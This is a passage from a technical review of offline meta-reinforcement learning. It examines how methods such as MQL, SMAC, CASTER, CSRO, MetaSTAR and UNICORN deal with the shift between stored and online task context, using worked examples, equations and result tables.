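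### Reusing old data in a new task

Fakoor, Chaudhari and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Q-Learning*, also let the agent change its weights at meta-test. A few hundred transitions from the new task are very little to train on, so their algorithm, MQL, adds stored transitions that resemble them. It adapts in three steps:

1. The agent collects 200 transitions in the new task and updates its policy on them.
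2. It trains a logistic classifier to tell these transitions from 200 to 400 transitions in the meta-training buffer. The classifier's input is $z$, which in MQL is the state of a recurrent network that has processed the episode so far.
3. It continues training on the meta-training buffer, where each transition's weight depends on how likely the classifier considers it to belong to the new task. This step can include 100 times as many updates as the first.

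The weight of a stored transition $\tau$ is the classifier's odds that it came from the new task:

$$\beta(\tau) = \frac{P(\text{new} \mid z_\tau)}{P(\text{old} \mid z_\tau)} = e^{-w^\top z_\tau},$$

where $w$ is the classifier's vector of coefficients. A transition with an 80% probability of being new gets a weight of 4, and one with a 10% probability gets about 0.11. The policy's weights $\theta$ then maximise

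$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \text{buffer}}\big[\beta(\tau)\,\ell^{\text{new}}(\theta;\tau)\big] - \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|\theta - \theta_{\text{meta}}\|^2.$$

Here $\ell^{\text{new}}$ is the training objective for the new task and $\theta_{\text{meta}}$ are the weights at the end of meta-training. The first term is a density-ratio correction, as in value learning, but the ratio now compares tasks as well as policies. The second keeps the policy from moving far on little evidence. Its strength depends on how uneven the weights are in a batch of $m$ stored transitions:

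$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{m}\,\frac{\big(\sum_k \beta_k\big)^2}{\sum_k \beta_k^2}.$$

$\lambda$ is 0 if all the weights are equal, 0.5 if half are equal and the rest are 0, and close to 1 if a few transitions dominate.

Fakoor and colleagues found that the old data improved returns over training on the new data alone, in tests where a simulated cheetah and ant each had to run forward or backward. MQL matched or beat existing methods in every standard benchmark environment except Walker-2D-Params and ant-goal. The ant-goal result is doubtful evidence against MQL, because Fakoor and colleagues took PEARL's training curves from its published code, and PEARL's ant-goal result is the one that did not reproduce.

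These benchmarks are also a weak test of reweighting. A version of MQL that kept its weights fixed and adapted only through $z$ was already competitive with PEARL. Fakoor and colleagues conclude that the training and test tasks in these benchmarks are quite similar. They therefore built two harder tests in which the cheetah's target speeds at meta-test lay outside the training range:

| Test | Typical weight of a stored transition | $\lambda$ |
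|---|---|---|
| Ant running forward or backward | 0.8 | 0.55 |
| Cheetah, training speeds 0–2.5, test speeds 2.5–3 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Cheetah, training speeds 0–1.5, test speeds 2.5–3 | about 0 | about 1 |

As the new task moves away from the old ones, the weights on the stored data fall and the data drop out of training. MQL clearly outperformed PEARL in the first cheetah test. In the second, it beat the version with fixed weights by a large margin, though returns varied widely between runs. The weights in the second test were close to zero, so the gain must have come almost entirely from training on the new transitions.

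A more harmful failure occurs if $z$ does not distinguish the tasks. *Meta Reinforcement Learning with Successor Feature Based Context* (2022) reports that the encoders from PEARL and MQL had difficulty inferring the task when each task's dataset had only 10,000 expert transitions. They had difficulty even with some fairly simple tasks, because their transitions were very similar. The experiment used the encoders within a different algorithm and did not test MQL's weights.

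However, the same problem would affect MQL's classifier. If $z$ were nearly the same in every task, every stored transition would get a weight near 1, and an ant that has to run forward would train on transitions in which running backward was rewarded. Such nearly equal weights would also bring $\lambda$ close to 0, so the penalty that should protect the policy would have almost no effect.

Very large weights can make training unstable too, so MQL caps them. It also regularises the classifier strongly, since Fakoor and colleagues would rather miss some useful transitions than include misleading ones. After deployment, the agent needs the meta-training buffer, which took up at most 3 GB in their experiments.

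### Collecting new episodes without rewards

An agent trained only on a fixed dataset has no online context to sample or reweight. SMAC (semi-supervised meta actor-critic), the method that Pong and colleagues propose, lets the agent return to the environment after offline training, but without receiving rewards there. It generates the missing rewards itself:

1. *Offline meta-training.* The program draws two batches from one task's dataset. The encoder computes $z$ from the first, and the second trains the networks. These include a reward decoder $r(s,a,z)$, which learns to reproduce the stored rewards. The decoder's squared error, instead of the critic's error, trains the encoder.
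2. *Online collection.* The agent draws $z$ from the prior, acts on it for an episode, and records only states and actions.
3. *Labelling.* The program picks a training task at random and computes $z$ from that task's stored context. The decoder then predicts the reward that each step of the new episode would have earned in that task.
4. *Continued training.* The program adds the labelled episode to that task's data, and the actor and critic continue training on the enlarged dataset.

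To limit extrapolation error during offline training, the actor learns to imitate stored actions and gives more weight to those with higher estimated value. When Pong and colleagues replaced this update with PEARL's, the agent struggled to learn from the offline data, and performance dropped most on the robot arm.

In the Ant Direction environment, for example, the reward is the ant's speed in the target direction, so an ant that runs north-west at a speed of 1 would earn about 0.71 per step if the target were north and −0.71 if it were east. SMAC can label the same run with rewards for either task. If it uses the eastward rewards, the run becomes an example of a failed attempt at that task, which the agent can use as context during training.

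Transition-reward shift is caused by a link between actions and tasks. The labelling weakens this link, as policy replaying does. The program chooses the task independently of the episode, so the label's task cannot be inferred from where the ant ran.

The new context still differs from the context at meta-test in one way. Every episode in it starts from a $z$ drawn from the prior, as in PEARL's encoder buffer, but at meta-test only the first episode does.

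### Results on locomotion and manipulation

Pong and colleagues tested SMAC in five locomotion environments and in Sawyer Manipulation, where a simulated robot arm pushes buttons, opens drawers and moves objects. The Sawyer dataset had 50 training tasks with 50 episodes each. A scripted policy collected the data by performing a randomly chosen behaviour, often not the rewarded one, and succeeded 46% of the time.

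After the offline phase alone, SMAC outperformed the earlier offline methods BOReL and MACAW in four of the six environments. After the online phase, it was significantly better than BOReL in all six and than MACAW in five. Neither earlier method could use the additional episodes, and both were designed for far larger datasets. For cheetah-vel, BOReL's original dataset had 400 million transitions and MACAW's had 100 million, compared with 240,000 for SMAC.

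Comparing SMAC with an agent that continues to train online with true rewards is more informative. Pong and colleagues plotted average returns over four runs and describe SMAC's performance as close to this agent's in all six environments. This suggests that using generated rewards instead of true ones reduced performance only slightly. The comparison does not establish that the improvement came from better use of online context, because the new episodes also gave the actor and critic more states and actions to train on.

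For the cheetah, the additional states and actions may account for the whole gain. Pong and colleagues found that freezing the encoder's replay buffer during the online phase worked better in that environment. With the buffer frozen, the agent's training contexts would still have come from the original dataset, yet its returns rose.

Another experiment used a harder version of Sawyer Manipulation, with eight possible behaviours instead of three. Collecting episodes in the training tasks did not improve returns on new tasks, but collecting them in the test tasks, still without rewards, steadily improved returns and gave results competitive with using true rewards. Pong and colleagues attribute the whole gain to experience of the new tasks' states. SMAC can therefore leave an agent unprepared for new tasks if their states differ too much from those in training. Access to the test tasks before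 deployment is a much stronger requirement than access to the training tasks.

### How accurate the generated rewards have to be

In Sawyer Manipulation, where every reward is either −1 or 0, the reward decoder's loss was about 0.2 on training tasks and 0.25 on test tasks. Pong and colleagues conclude that SMAC does not need a particularly accurate decoder. If these figures are mean squared errors, the decoder was barely accurate, because always predicting −0.5 would give an error of 0.25.

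The SMAC paper explains why inaccurate rewards might do little harm. Meta-reinforcement learning should prepare an agent for any task, so there is no "incorrect" training data, and an episode with the wrong rewards is practice for a different task. But this argument requires the rewards within each task to be consistent. SMAC puts generated rewards in the same dataset as true ones, so if the two differ, the context may reflect one reward function and the critic's batch another.

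The training data also determine whether the decoder can learn to recognise failures. The scripted arm's data include many failures, because its behaviour often did not match the rewarded task. In the original five-task example, every stored reward is 1, so a decoder that predicts 1 for every action fits the data perfectly but would label every failed attempt as a success. Pong and colleagues did not test SMAC on expert data of this kind, where accurate labels for failures would be most useful.

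Tasks with different dynamics pose another problem. In Walker Param and Hopper Param, two of the five locomotion environments, the tasks differ in properties such as friction and joint mass. SMAC's pseudocode adds each new episode to a dataset regardless of which task the episode came from, so an episode from a heavy robot could end up in a light robot's data, and relabeling the rewards wouldn't correct the transitions. Returns still improved in both environments, so either the implementation avoids this mixing or the agent can learn despite it.

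The method also depends on interaction that takes little effort and carries little risk. Pong and colleagues list robots with automatic safeguards and resets, web navigation and video games as suitable cases, and acknowledge that the assumption will not always hold. The assumption is hardest to satisfy where people chose offline training because trial and error was dangerous, since a robot can do just as much damage in an episode without rewards.

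Newer offline methods mostly keep the dataset fixed and change what the encoder learns from it. Wang, Li and colleagues compare FLORA with several such methods, including CSRO, which reduces the behaviour policy's influence on $z$. *Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning with Transformer-based World Models for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* likewise aims to remove that influence. These methods don't need SMAC's second phase, but their agents still train without online context.

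### Why not explore more conservatively

An agent could also reduce context shift by exploring only in ways that resemble its dataset. Pong and colleagues reject this approach because an agent that learns its own exploration strategy can collect better data than the behaviour policy did, and so adapt faster.

BOReL's point robot on the semicircle illustrates the argument. If its dataset came only from experts that each went straight to their own goal, a conservative agent would guess one goal per episode, and with two independent guesses it would find the reward only 23% of the time. It would never sweep along the semicircle, because no expert did.

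The case for training on such context is weaker when familiar behaviour is enough to identify the task. In some environments, for example, IDAQ's filter recovered most of the performance lost with online context, without any new training data. Pong and colleagues did not compare SMAC with a conservative explorer, so their results do not settle whether this training is needed.

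## Stochastic exploration at deployment

SMAC leaves the agent's exploration unchanged and trains the rest of the agent to work with it. Other methods change the exploration so that online context looks more like buffer context. IDAQ discards unfamiliar episodes. CASTER, which Wang and colleagues proposed in 2020, explores more randomly, on the theory that varied transitions are closer to what a replay buffer supplies.

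### CASTER's explorer and actor

PEARL uses the same policy to explore a new task and to perform it. These two jobs conflict, because random actions can reveal more about a task but lower the return once the agent knows what the task is. CASTER divides the work among three networks:

1. The explorer collects the context. Wang and colleagues train it with SAC, and in a new task it still draws each action at random from its learned distribution.
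2. The task encoder computes $z$. It treats the transitions as nodes of a graph, so the weight of each one can depend on the others, unlike in PEARL's encoder.
3. The actor performs the task, given $z$. It acts deterministically, so the explorer's randomness does not reduce the final return.

The explorer also has its own training reward, which includes a bonus for transitions that help identify the task. Equations 9 and 10 of the paper appear to give this bonus opposite signs, so one of them would penalise these transitions. The stated aim is to reward them, but the equations alone do not show which sign the experiments used.

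CASTER's performance drop with online context was up to 75% smaller than PEARL's. Its contexts also covered a wider range of rewards in ant-goal, from about −25 to 0 in its exploration episodes, compared with −7 to −3 for PEARL, so CASTER's explorer had been both close to the goal and far from it.

Neither result shows how much the randomness contributed. CASTER differs from PEARL in its explorer, bonus, and encoder, and in training the encoder only on the explorer's episodes. Any of these could reduce the loss.

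In the point-robot ablation, the agent did badly when Wang and colleagues used a uniformly random explorer. No policy over a bounded set of actions has higher entropy than a uniformly random one, so entropy cannot be all that matters.

However, this comparison does not isolate the effect of entropy either, because the random explorer also lacks what the trained one learned from its bonus. Switching off the separate explorer, as Wang and colleagues did in another version, removes both the bonus and the extra randomness. A cleaner experiment would keep the bonus and vary only how randomly the explorer acts. It would also have to retrain the encoder each time, since an encoder trained on noisy episodes might be less accurate on steady ones.

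### Four premises about entropy

The case for a stochastic explorer rests on four premises:

1. Buffer context covers more states, actions and rewards than online context.
2. The agent needs this coverage to infer the task.
3. Higher entropy widens the explorer's coverage.
4. Wider coverage makes online context more like buffer context.

A random batch from a replay buffer filled over a long training run usually covers more than a single exploration episode, but a dataset from experts can cover less. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) illustrate this in *Context Shift Reduction for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* with a point robot whose stored trajectories for each task all lead towards that task's goal. An agent that wandered for one episode would cover more ground than the whole dataset for that task.

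The agent does not always need wide coverage either. In cheetah-vel, the reward at each step is the negative absolute difference between the current and target velocities, minus a small penalty for the action. Suppose the cheetah moves at a velocity of 0.2 and receives a reward of −1.8 before the action penalty. The target velocity must be 2.0 or −1.6, and if all targets lie between 0 and 3, it is 2.0. A single transition is then enough to identify the task.

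Random exploration should therefore work well in cheetah-vel. *Robust Task Representations for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Learning* (2022) presents CORRO, an offline method, and tests it and several other methods with context from a uniformly random policy. All of them adapted well in cheetah-vel. On point-robot, CORRO and a supervised baseline did better than the rest, so encoder quality mattered there.

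Random context is harder to use on point-robot because rewards near the start differ little between goals. Suppose every goal is at distance 1 from the start and the reward is minus the distance to the goal. While the robot is within a distance $d$ of the start, its distance to any goal is between $1-d$ and $1+d$, so the rewards for two goals can differ by at most $2d$. This limit is 0.2 at $d = 0.1$, compared with 2 for a robot that reaches the semicircle. The small differences near the start can still identify the goal in a noiseless simulator, but an encoder trained on robots that crossed the whole area may never have had to use them.

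If a task gives a reward only near the goal, the agent has to travel, because every context without a reward leaves many goals possible. The agent needs a transition that distinguishes the remaining tasks, and wide coverage is one way to find it.

### Random steps and committed guesses

The third premise rests on a confusion between action entropy and state entropy. SAC's bonus rewards randomness in the choice of action, but coverage depends on the variety of states visited. Independent random actions largely cancel out over time, so an agent can stay near its starting point even when its policy has very high action entropy.

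Consider a point that takes 200 steps of length 0.1, each in an independent random direction. Its typical (root-mean-square) distance from the start at the end is

$$0.1 \times \sqrt{200} \approx 1.4.$$

It ends more than 3 units away only about 1% of the time. If it picks one random direction and keeps moving that way, it ends exactly 20 units away.

Posterior sampling produces this second kind of movement because it randomizes the choice of $z$, and the agent then acts on that guess for the whole episode. However, each episode covers only a narrow strip. If the guesses are too similar, the agent can collect only a narrow range of rewards, as PEARL did in ant-goal.

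In an intermediate strategy where the correlation between the directions of successive steps is 0.9 and fades geometrically with the gap between steps, the point typically ends about 6 units from the start. A trained explorer can also combine steady movement with noise. If each step adds a fixed movement of 0.05 to a random step of length 0.1, the steady movement carries the point about 10 units in the chosen direction, and the noise typically moves it about 1 unit to either side. This is one reason a trained explorer such as CASTER's could do much better than a uniformly random one despite having less entropy.

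Rakelly and colleagues tested whether PEARL needs randomness in $z$. They placed 100 training goals and another 100 test goals on the edge of a semicircle. At meta-test, a point robot received rewards only within a certain radius of the goal. During meta-training, it received rewards everywhere, because learning many sparse-reward tasks from scratch is extremely difficult. They also trained a second version of PEARL whose encoder produced a single value of $z$ instead of a distribution.

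The second version could not solve the task, although its policy still chose actions at random. Rakelly and colleagues explain that this randomness was the same at every time step, which prevented the robot from following any one plan for long. The deterministic encoder also produces the same $z$ each time the context is empty, so the agent cannot switch to a different guess before it has collected some evidence.

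This is good evidence that noise in each action cannot replace a varied choice of hypotheses when rewards are sparse. It is weaker evidence about what a policy trained to explore can do, because this one was trained to perform tasks, with no separate reward for exploring. The two versions also differed during training, so the deterministic one may have learned a less useful $z$ as well as explored less.

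The standard version began to adapt after five episodes on average. With a reward radius of 0.2, an agent that made independent random guesses and committed to each one would find the goal within five episodes about half the time, so this result does not require much learning from failed guesses.

Rakelly and colleagues also give a more general reason why action entropy is an indirect tool. Off-policy methods that train a critic by bootstrapping do not directly optimise which states the policy visits. An agent trained with these methods can learn effective exploration only if its rewards favour the right states. CASTER's bonus is meant to make the rewards do this.

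### Smooth data and a jittery explorer

The fourth premise fails when the stored data cover a narrower range of behaviour than the explorer produces. Pong and colleagues give the example of a robot arm with smooth human recordings and a jittery explorer. The jitter may come from flaws in what the policy learned or from its random choice of actions. Raising the policy's entropy would make the jitter stronger and move the context further from the stored data.

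Pong and colleagues offer this as an illustration and did not run the experiment, but a simple model shows how large the effect on the actions could be. Suppose that in some state the stored actions and the explorer's actions are both Gaussian with the same mean, and have standard deviations $\sigma_{\text{buf}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{on}}$. The KL divergence of the explorer's actions from the stored ones is

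$$\ln\frac{\sigma_{\text{buf}}}{\sigma_{\text{on}}} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{on}}^2}{2\sigma_{\text{buf}}^2} - \frac{1}{2}.$$

The following table gives the divergence for one component of one action:

| Stored data | Steady explorer ($\sigma_{\text{on}} = 0.05$) | Noisy explorer ($\sigma_{\text{on}} = 0.3$) |
|---|---|---|
| Replay buffer of noisy policies ($\sigma_{\text{buf}} = 0.3$) | 1.3 | 0 |
| Smooth demonstrations ($\sigma_{\text{buf}} = 0.05$) | 0 | 15.7 |

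The same increase in noise removes the difference in one case but creates a much larger one in the other. The divergence in the bottom row is so large because many of the noisy explorer's actions have almost zero probability under the distribution of demonstrated actions. The harm depends on the encoder, since an encoder that ignores small movements would produce nearly the same $z$ either way.

So the explorer should be as random as the behaviour policy. A stochastic explorer suits a buffer from SAC training, because SAC's entropy bonus made the stored behaviour random too. A more deterministic explorer suits recordings of human experts.

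CASTER avoids much of this problem because its encoder trains on the explorer's own episodes, which would resemble online context even if the explorer acted with little randomness. CASTER's smaller performance loss is therefore not clear evidence that *entropy* made the training and online contexts more similar.

The evidence that online context became more like buffer context is indirect. Returns show that online context became more useful, which could happen without it becoming more like buffer context. The reward ranges show that it became more varied, but a reward of −25 makes it more like buffer context only if the buffer contexts also contain such rewards. A direct test would compare the distributions of $z$ from the two kinds of context for each task, at several levels of entropy. Pong and colleagues examined the encoder's output, but they measured its distance from the prior and did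 not vary the explorer's randomness.

### Random opening actions

A simpler method is to act at random for a short time at the start of a new task. Gao and colleagues use this in CSRO, together with an encoder designed to ignore the behaviour policy. They call it non-prior context collection, because the agent does not begin with a $z$ drawn from the prior. It has four steps:

1. The agent takes random actions for a set number of steps.
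2. It computes $z$ from the resulting transitions.
3. It acts on this $z$, adds each new transition to the context, and recomputes $z$ after every step.
4. When the exploration episode ends, it computes a final $z$ from the whole context and starts the episode that counts.

Stochastic exploration is meant to stop the agent from confirming its own first guess. If the robots in the stored data always ran towards their goals, the encoder may infer the goal from the direction of movement, as BOReL's encoder did without relabelled rewards. An agent that draws $z$ from the prior then runs in an arbitrary direction, and the encoder infers that the goal lies that way. Gao and colleagues observed this in OffPearl, a version of PEARL that trains on fixed datasets. After exploring in one direction, the agent kept going that way instead of going to the goal.

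Random actions weaken this misleading signal because they point in many directions and CSRO's encoder averages its estimates over the transitions. If each estimate contained a unit vector in the direction of movement, the average would have length 1 over a straight run, but typically $1/\sqrt{20}$, or about 0.22, over 20 independent random steps. Random actions therefore give the rewards more influence on the result, provided the encoder has learned to use them.

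This benefit does not require online context to resemble the buffer. In the point-robot example, random steps near the start look less like the stored runs than a committed run does, but they help because they do not depend on the agent's first guess.

Gao and colleagues compared five methods with and without random opening actions. Higher returns are better in all three environments, and in the last one the tasks differ in the walking robot's physical properties, such as mass and friction:

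| Method | Point-robot, without → with | Cheetah-vel, without → with | Walker, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSRO | −9.2 → −6.4 | −68.5 → −48.4 | 319.7 → 344.2 |
| FOCAL | −14.9 → −11.8 | −69.5 → −60.9 | 247.5 → 253.3 |
| OffPearl | −17.8 → −17.0 | −162.8 → −133.7 | 262.0 → 284.5 |
| CORRO | −10.5 → −7.8 | −92.1 → −65.6 | 275.2 → 312.5 |
| BOReL | −23.2 → −21.6 | −56.1 → −90.1 | 245.8 → 260.6 |

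The average return rose in 14 of the 15 comparisons, and this consistency is more persuasive than any single result. Most of the individual differences are uncertain because the reported spreads around the two averages overlap in all but three cases (CSRO on point-robot and cheetah-vel, and FOCAL on point-robot).

BOReL's lower return in cheetah-vel is the exception. BOReL already updates its belief after every step and learns to explore as part of its policy, so random actions may have replaced better exploration. This is only a guess, and BOReL's small gains in the other two environments do not support it.

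Gao and colleagues also ran FOCAL and OffPearl with stored context, which makes it possible to calculate how much of the loss the new strategy recovered:

| Method and environment | Stored context | Online context, ordinary exploration | Online context, random opening | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOCAL, point-robot | −4.4 | −14.9 | −11.8 | 30% |
| OffPearl, point-robot | −5.1 | −17.8 | −17.0 | 6% |
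| FOCAL, cheetah-vel | −45.7 | −69.5 | −60.9 | 36% |
| OffPearl, cheetah-vel | −123.0 | −162.8 | −133.7 | 73% |

Random opening actions thus help, but they usually recover less than half of the loss. IDAQ's filter recovered a larger share for FOCAL in the same two environments, although the datasets and the amount of exploration differed.

Some of the gain may also come from more frequent updates to $z$. Ordinary exploration starts from a $z$ drawn from the prior and updates it only after collecting some context, whereas the new strategy recomputes $z$ after every step. Testing an agent that takes random opening actions but keeps one $z$ for the rest of the episode would separate the effect of the updates from that of the random actions.

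### Random openings with sparse rewards

*Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning with Transformer-based World Models for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* introduces MetaSTAR, whose agent also acts at random for the first $L_c$ steps. The agent stores the latest $L_c$ transitions in a queue. After the random steps, it infers $z$ from the queue at each step and follows its policy.

The listed context size is 100 transitions for 200-step episodes, and 30 for the 60-step episodes of a point robot with sparse rewards. If $L_c$ equals the context size, the agent acts at random for the first half of its first episode. By the end of that episode, transitions from the policy have replaced all the random ones in the queue, whereas CSRO keeps its random transitions in the context.

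MetaSTAR's ablations vary its world model, training penalties and several settings, but none removes the random opening. Even with that opening, a gap between stored and online context remained in some environments. On the sparse point-robot task, the average return was 42 with stored context and 21 with online context. In cheetah-vel, it was −33 with stored context and −60 with online context, even though random movement should identify the target speed there. In several other environments, the two returns were nearly equal.

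The geometry helps explain the loss on the sparse task. The goal is at distance 1 from the start, and the robot earns a reward only within 0.2 of the goal, so it must get at least 0.8 from the start. After 30 random steps of length 0.1, it is that far from the start only about 12% of the time, and even then it may have gone in the wrong direction. Most random openings therefore contain no reward, and the first $z$ is inferred from very little evidence.

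Random actions may also have resembled the training data more closely in these experiments than they would elsewhere. Gao and colleagues collected their data with policies saved at different points in SAC training, and MetaSTAR's datasets are complete replay buffers from SAC agents. Both sources can include the clumsy behaviour of agents early in training. An encoder trained only on expert data might never have been trained on random movement, and starting with random actions could then do more harm than good.

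### Learning to explore from fixed data

An agent that can interact with its training tasks could learn a better way to begin than taking random actions. Gao and colleagues mention MetaCURE as one method that trains a separate exploration policy this way. They consider this approach difficult to use in offline training, because an exploration policy that learns from a fixed dataset stays close to the behaviour in that dataset. Offline methods also discourage unfamiliar actions to limit extrapolation error, but exploration often requires such actions.

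Offline agents can sometimes overcome this obstacle. BOReL learned its sweep along the semicircle from fixed datasets, helped by varied data and relabelled rewards. An offline agent can sometimes combine the pieces of a good search if the data contain them. Random actions are more attractive when those pieces are missing.

### The cost of random behaviour

Benchmark scores usually exclude the rewards an agent loses while exploring. In CSRO's evaluation, the agent first collects its context with random actions and then starts a new episode for its score. MetaSTAR's pseudocode computes the return over an episode that includes the random steps, but the reported return of 230 in Ant Direction is close to the 236 achieved with stored context. An agent that moved at random for half an episode would be very unlikely to score that well, so the reported return presumably comes from a later episode.

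In deployment, the agent loses reward to random exploration in every new task. In cheetah-vel with target speeds between 1 and 3, a cheetah whose random actions don't move it forward misses the target speed by 2 on average, and so loses about 2 points per step. Over twenty steps, it would lose about 40 points. FOCAL gained 8.6 points per episode from its random opening, so it would need about five episodes in the same task to make up the loss. The net loss would be somewhat smaller, because an agent that explores with a wrong $z$ also loses reward. The loss is negligible for a robot that keeps the same task for months, but it could outweigh the benefit for one whose task changes every few episodes.

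Random exploration can also do more serious harm than losing reward. Random forces on the joints of a walking robot can make it fall, and random movements of a robot arm can damage whatever is nearby. Starting with random actions brings back the trial and error that offline training is often meant to avoid, when the agent knows least about its task. CASTER's explorer learns which actions are worth trying, but it does so by interacting with the training tasks, which an offline agent cannot do.

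## Task encoders that ignore who collected the data

Several offline methods try to train an encoder whose $z$ depends on the task but not on the policy that gathered the context. Such an encoder would ignore the direction in which the agent happens to move, which is a misleading clue in the context. The agent would then not need random opening actions to weaken that clue.

Suppose an ant has to run either east or west. It earns 1 for each step in the right direction and −1 for each step in the wrong one. The stored data come from two experts that always run the right way, so every eastward step belongs to the east task, every westward step belongs to the west task, and every reward is 1. An encoder can identify the task from the direction of travel alone.

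In a new west task, the ant first guesses east and earns −1 per step. An encoder that combined direction and reward would infer west, but one that uses only direction infers east, so the ant keeps running the wrong way. Both encoders fit the stored data perfectly, so training does not favour the first.

This shortcut also appears in trained agents. MetaSTAR's encoder normally receives the previous reward with each state, but *Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning with Transformer-based World Models for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* removed the reward in one experiment. On the point robot with sparse rewards, tasks differ only in the goal's position, so without rewards the encoder could identify a task only from how the robot moved. Returns fell only slightly with buffer context, which means that movement alone revealed most of what the agent needed, but they fell substantially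 with online context.

### Measuring what $z$ contains

Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another. For variables $X$ and $Y$ it is

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\log_2\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)} = H(X) - H(X \mid Y),$$

where $H(X)$ is the entropy of $X$, or the uncertainty about it, and $H(X \mid Y)$ is the average uncertainty that remains once $Y$ is known. With two equally likely tasks, the entropy of the task is 1 bit, and a $z$ that always identifies the task has 1 bit of mutual information with it. The conditional version, $I(X;Y \mid W)$, measures what $Y$ adds about $X$ for someone who already knows $W$.

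Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Information Theoretic Framework of Context-Based Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, use this measure to compare encoders. Their framework, UNICORN, splits the context $X$ into a behaviour part $X_b = (s,a)$, which depends mainly on the policy, and a task part $X_t = (r,s')$, which depends on the task once the state and action are fixed. The information that $z$ contains about the context then splits exactly into two terms:

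$$I(Z;X) = I(Z;X_t \mid X_b) + I(Z;X_b).$$

The first term is what $z$ records about rewards and next states beyond what the states and actions already imply. The second is what it records about the states and actions themselves. Li and colleagues argue that the information about the task $M$ lies between the first term and the sum:

$$I(Z;X_t \mid X_b) \;\le\; I(Z;M) \;\le\; I(Z;X).$$

In the data from the two ant experts, the reward is always 1, so the first term is zero for every possible encoder. To make the comparison informative, suppose instead that each expert runs the right way 90% of the time and the wrong way 10% of the time. For contexts of a single transition, four simple encoders have the following values, in bits:

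| What $z$ records | $I(Z;M)$ | $I(Z;X_t \mid X_b)$ | $I(Z;X_b)$ | $I(Z;X)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction only | 0.53 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The correct goal | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 1 |
| Reward only | 0 | 0.47 | 0 | 0.47 |
| Direction and reward | 1 | 0.47 | 1 | 1.47 |

The upper bound holds in every row, because $z$ can't contain more information about the task than about the context. The lower bound fails for the reward-only encoder. Its $z$ is useless on its own, since 90% of the rewards are positive in both tasks, yet its first term is as high as that of the encoder that identifies the goal.

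Li and colleagues state that their bounds hold only up to a constant. For contexts with finitely many possible values, putting back the constants that the proof drops gives

$$I(Z;M) \;\ge\; I(Z;X_t \mid X_b) - H(X_t \mid X_b).$$

This bound is trivial because its right-hand side is never positive and mutual information is never negative. The decomposition is still exact and useful for describing what an encoder does, but increasing the first term does not by itself ensure that $z$ identifies the task.

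Training should not push $I(Z;X_b)$ to zero either, because the experts' behaviour depends on the goal, so an encoder that identifies the goal also carries information about behaviour (0.53 bits here). A better measure of unwanted dependence is $I(Z;X_b \mid M)$, the information about behaviour that remains in $z$ once the task is known. It is 0 for the encoder that identifies the goal and 0.47 bits for each of the other three.

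### FOCAL, CORRO, CSRO and UNICORN

FOCAL trains its encoder to give similar values of $z$ to contexts from the same task and different values to contexts from different tasks. For two contexts from tasks $i$ and $j$, the loss is

$$\|z_i - z_j\|^2 \ \text{ if } i=j, \qquad \frac{\beta}{\|z_i - z_j\|^n + \epsilon} \ \text{ if } i \ne j.$$

The FOCAL loss doesn't depend on whether the encoder identifies a task from rewards or from the direction of travel. With contexts of 100 transitions, the average direction identifies the ant's task almost perfectly, even when the experts make mistakes 10% of the time, so an encoder could achieve a low loss without using rewards.

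Li and colleagues conclude that FOCAL raises the whole sum $I(Z;X)$, including the behaviour term. However, FOCAL's objective matches $I(Z;X)$ only approximately. In the table, the encoder that records both direction and reward has the highest $I(Z;X)$, but FOCAL would penalise it for giving two different values of $z$ in the same task.

CORRO raises only $I(Z;X_t \mid X_b)$. It compares a stored transition with alternatives that have the same state and action but the reward and next state of another task. An eastward step with a reward of 1 and an eastward step with a reward of −1 have the same direction, so the encoder has to use the reward to tell them apart.

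The alternatives come from a generative model or from randomised rewards, and a generative model works poorly when its training data are narrow. If the west expert never runs east, its data contain only rewards of 1, and a model trained on them may well predict 1 for an eastward step too, making the alternative identical to the original. On Ant Direction datasets of uniformly random, medium and expert quality, CORRO earned average returns of 1, 8 and −4, compared with 81, 220 and 279 for UNICORN's self-supervised version. Li and colleagues suspect that CORRO's generator caused the failure.

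CSRO keeps FOCAL's loss and adds a penalty on the behaviour term. A second network tries to predict $z$ from the state and action alone, and the encoder pays a penalty when this network predicts the matching $z$ better than a $z$ from another task. In information terms, CSRO's objective is roughly

$$I(Z;X) - \lambda I(Z;X_b) = I(Z;X_t \mid X_b) + (1-\lambda)\,I(Z;X_b).$$

This is FOCAL's term when $\lambda = 0$ and CORRO's when $\lambda = 1$. A stronger penalty can remove information about the task. With $\lambda = 2$, the four encoders in the table score −1, −0.06, 0.47 and −0.53, so the reward-only encoder scores highest even though it carries no information about the goal.

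Li and colleagues propose two encoders. UNICORN-SUP learns to classify contexts by the training task they came from. UNICORN-SS combines FOCAL's loss with a decoder that predicts the reward and next state from $z$, the state and the action. Because the decoder already receives the action, a $z$ that records only direction does not improve its predictions. FOCAL's loss discourages the encoder from merely copying each reward into $z$. In Ant Direction, with buffer context from new tasks, the average return was 220 with the decoder alone, 217 with FOCAL alone and 267 with both.

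To test robustness, Li and colleagues replaced the buffer context for each new task with context from policies trained on all the tasks, at many stages of training. An ant that had to run north might thus receive context from a policy trained to run south. These are the average returns before and after the replacement:

| Environment | FOCAL | CORRO | CSRO | UNICORN-SS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah running forward or backward | 1186 → 861 | 704 → 245 | 1180 → 458 | 1307 → 1296 |
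| Ant Direction | 217 → 173 | 148 → 120 | 276 → 233 | 267 → 236 |
| Cheetah-vel | −22 → −97 | −37 → −112 | −28 → −102 | −22 → −94 |

Li and colleagues present the four methods, in column order, as steps towards more robust encoders. Results in the first environment only partly support this. UNICORN-SS lost almost none of its return there, but CORRO and CSRO lost about 60% of theirs, compared with 27% for FOCAL, although results varied widely between runs.

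In cheetah-vel, all four methods lost between 72 and 75 points. The encoders apparently misinterpreted combinations of speed and reward that were absent from the training data. The information terms are all averages over the stored data, so they don't constrain how an encoder handles a context unlike any in the buffer. Missing information is an unlikely cause, since a single reward narrows the target speed to at most two values.

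### Making the policy hard to recognise

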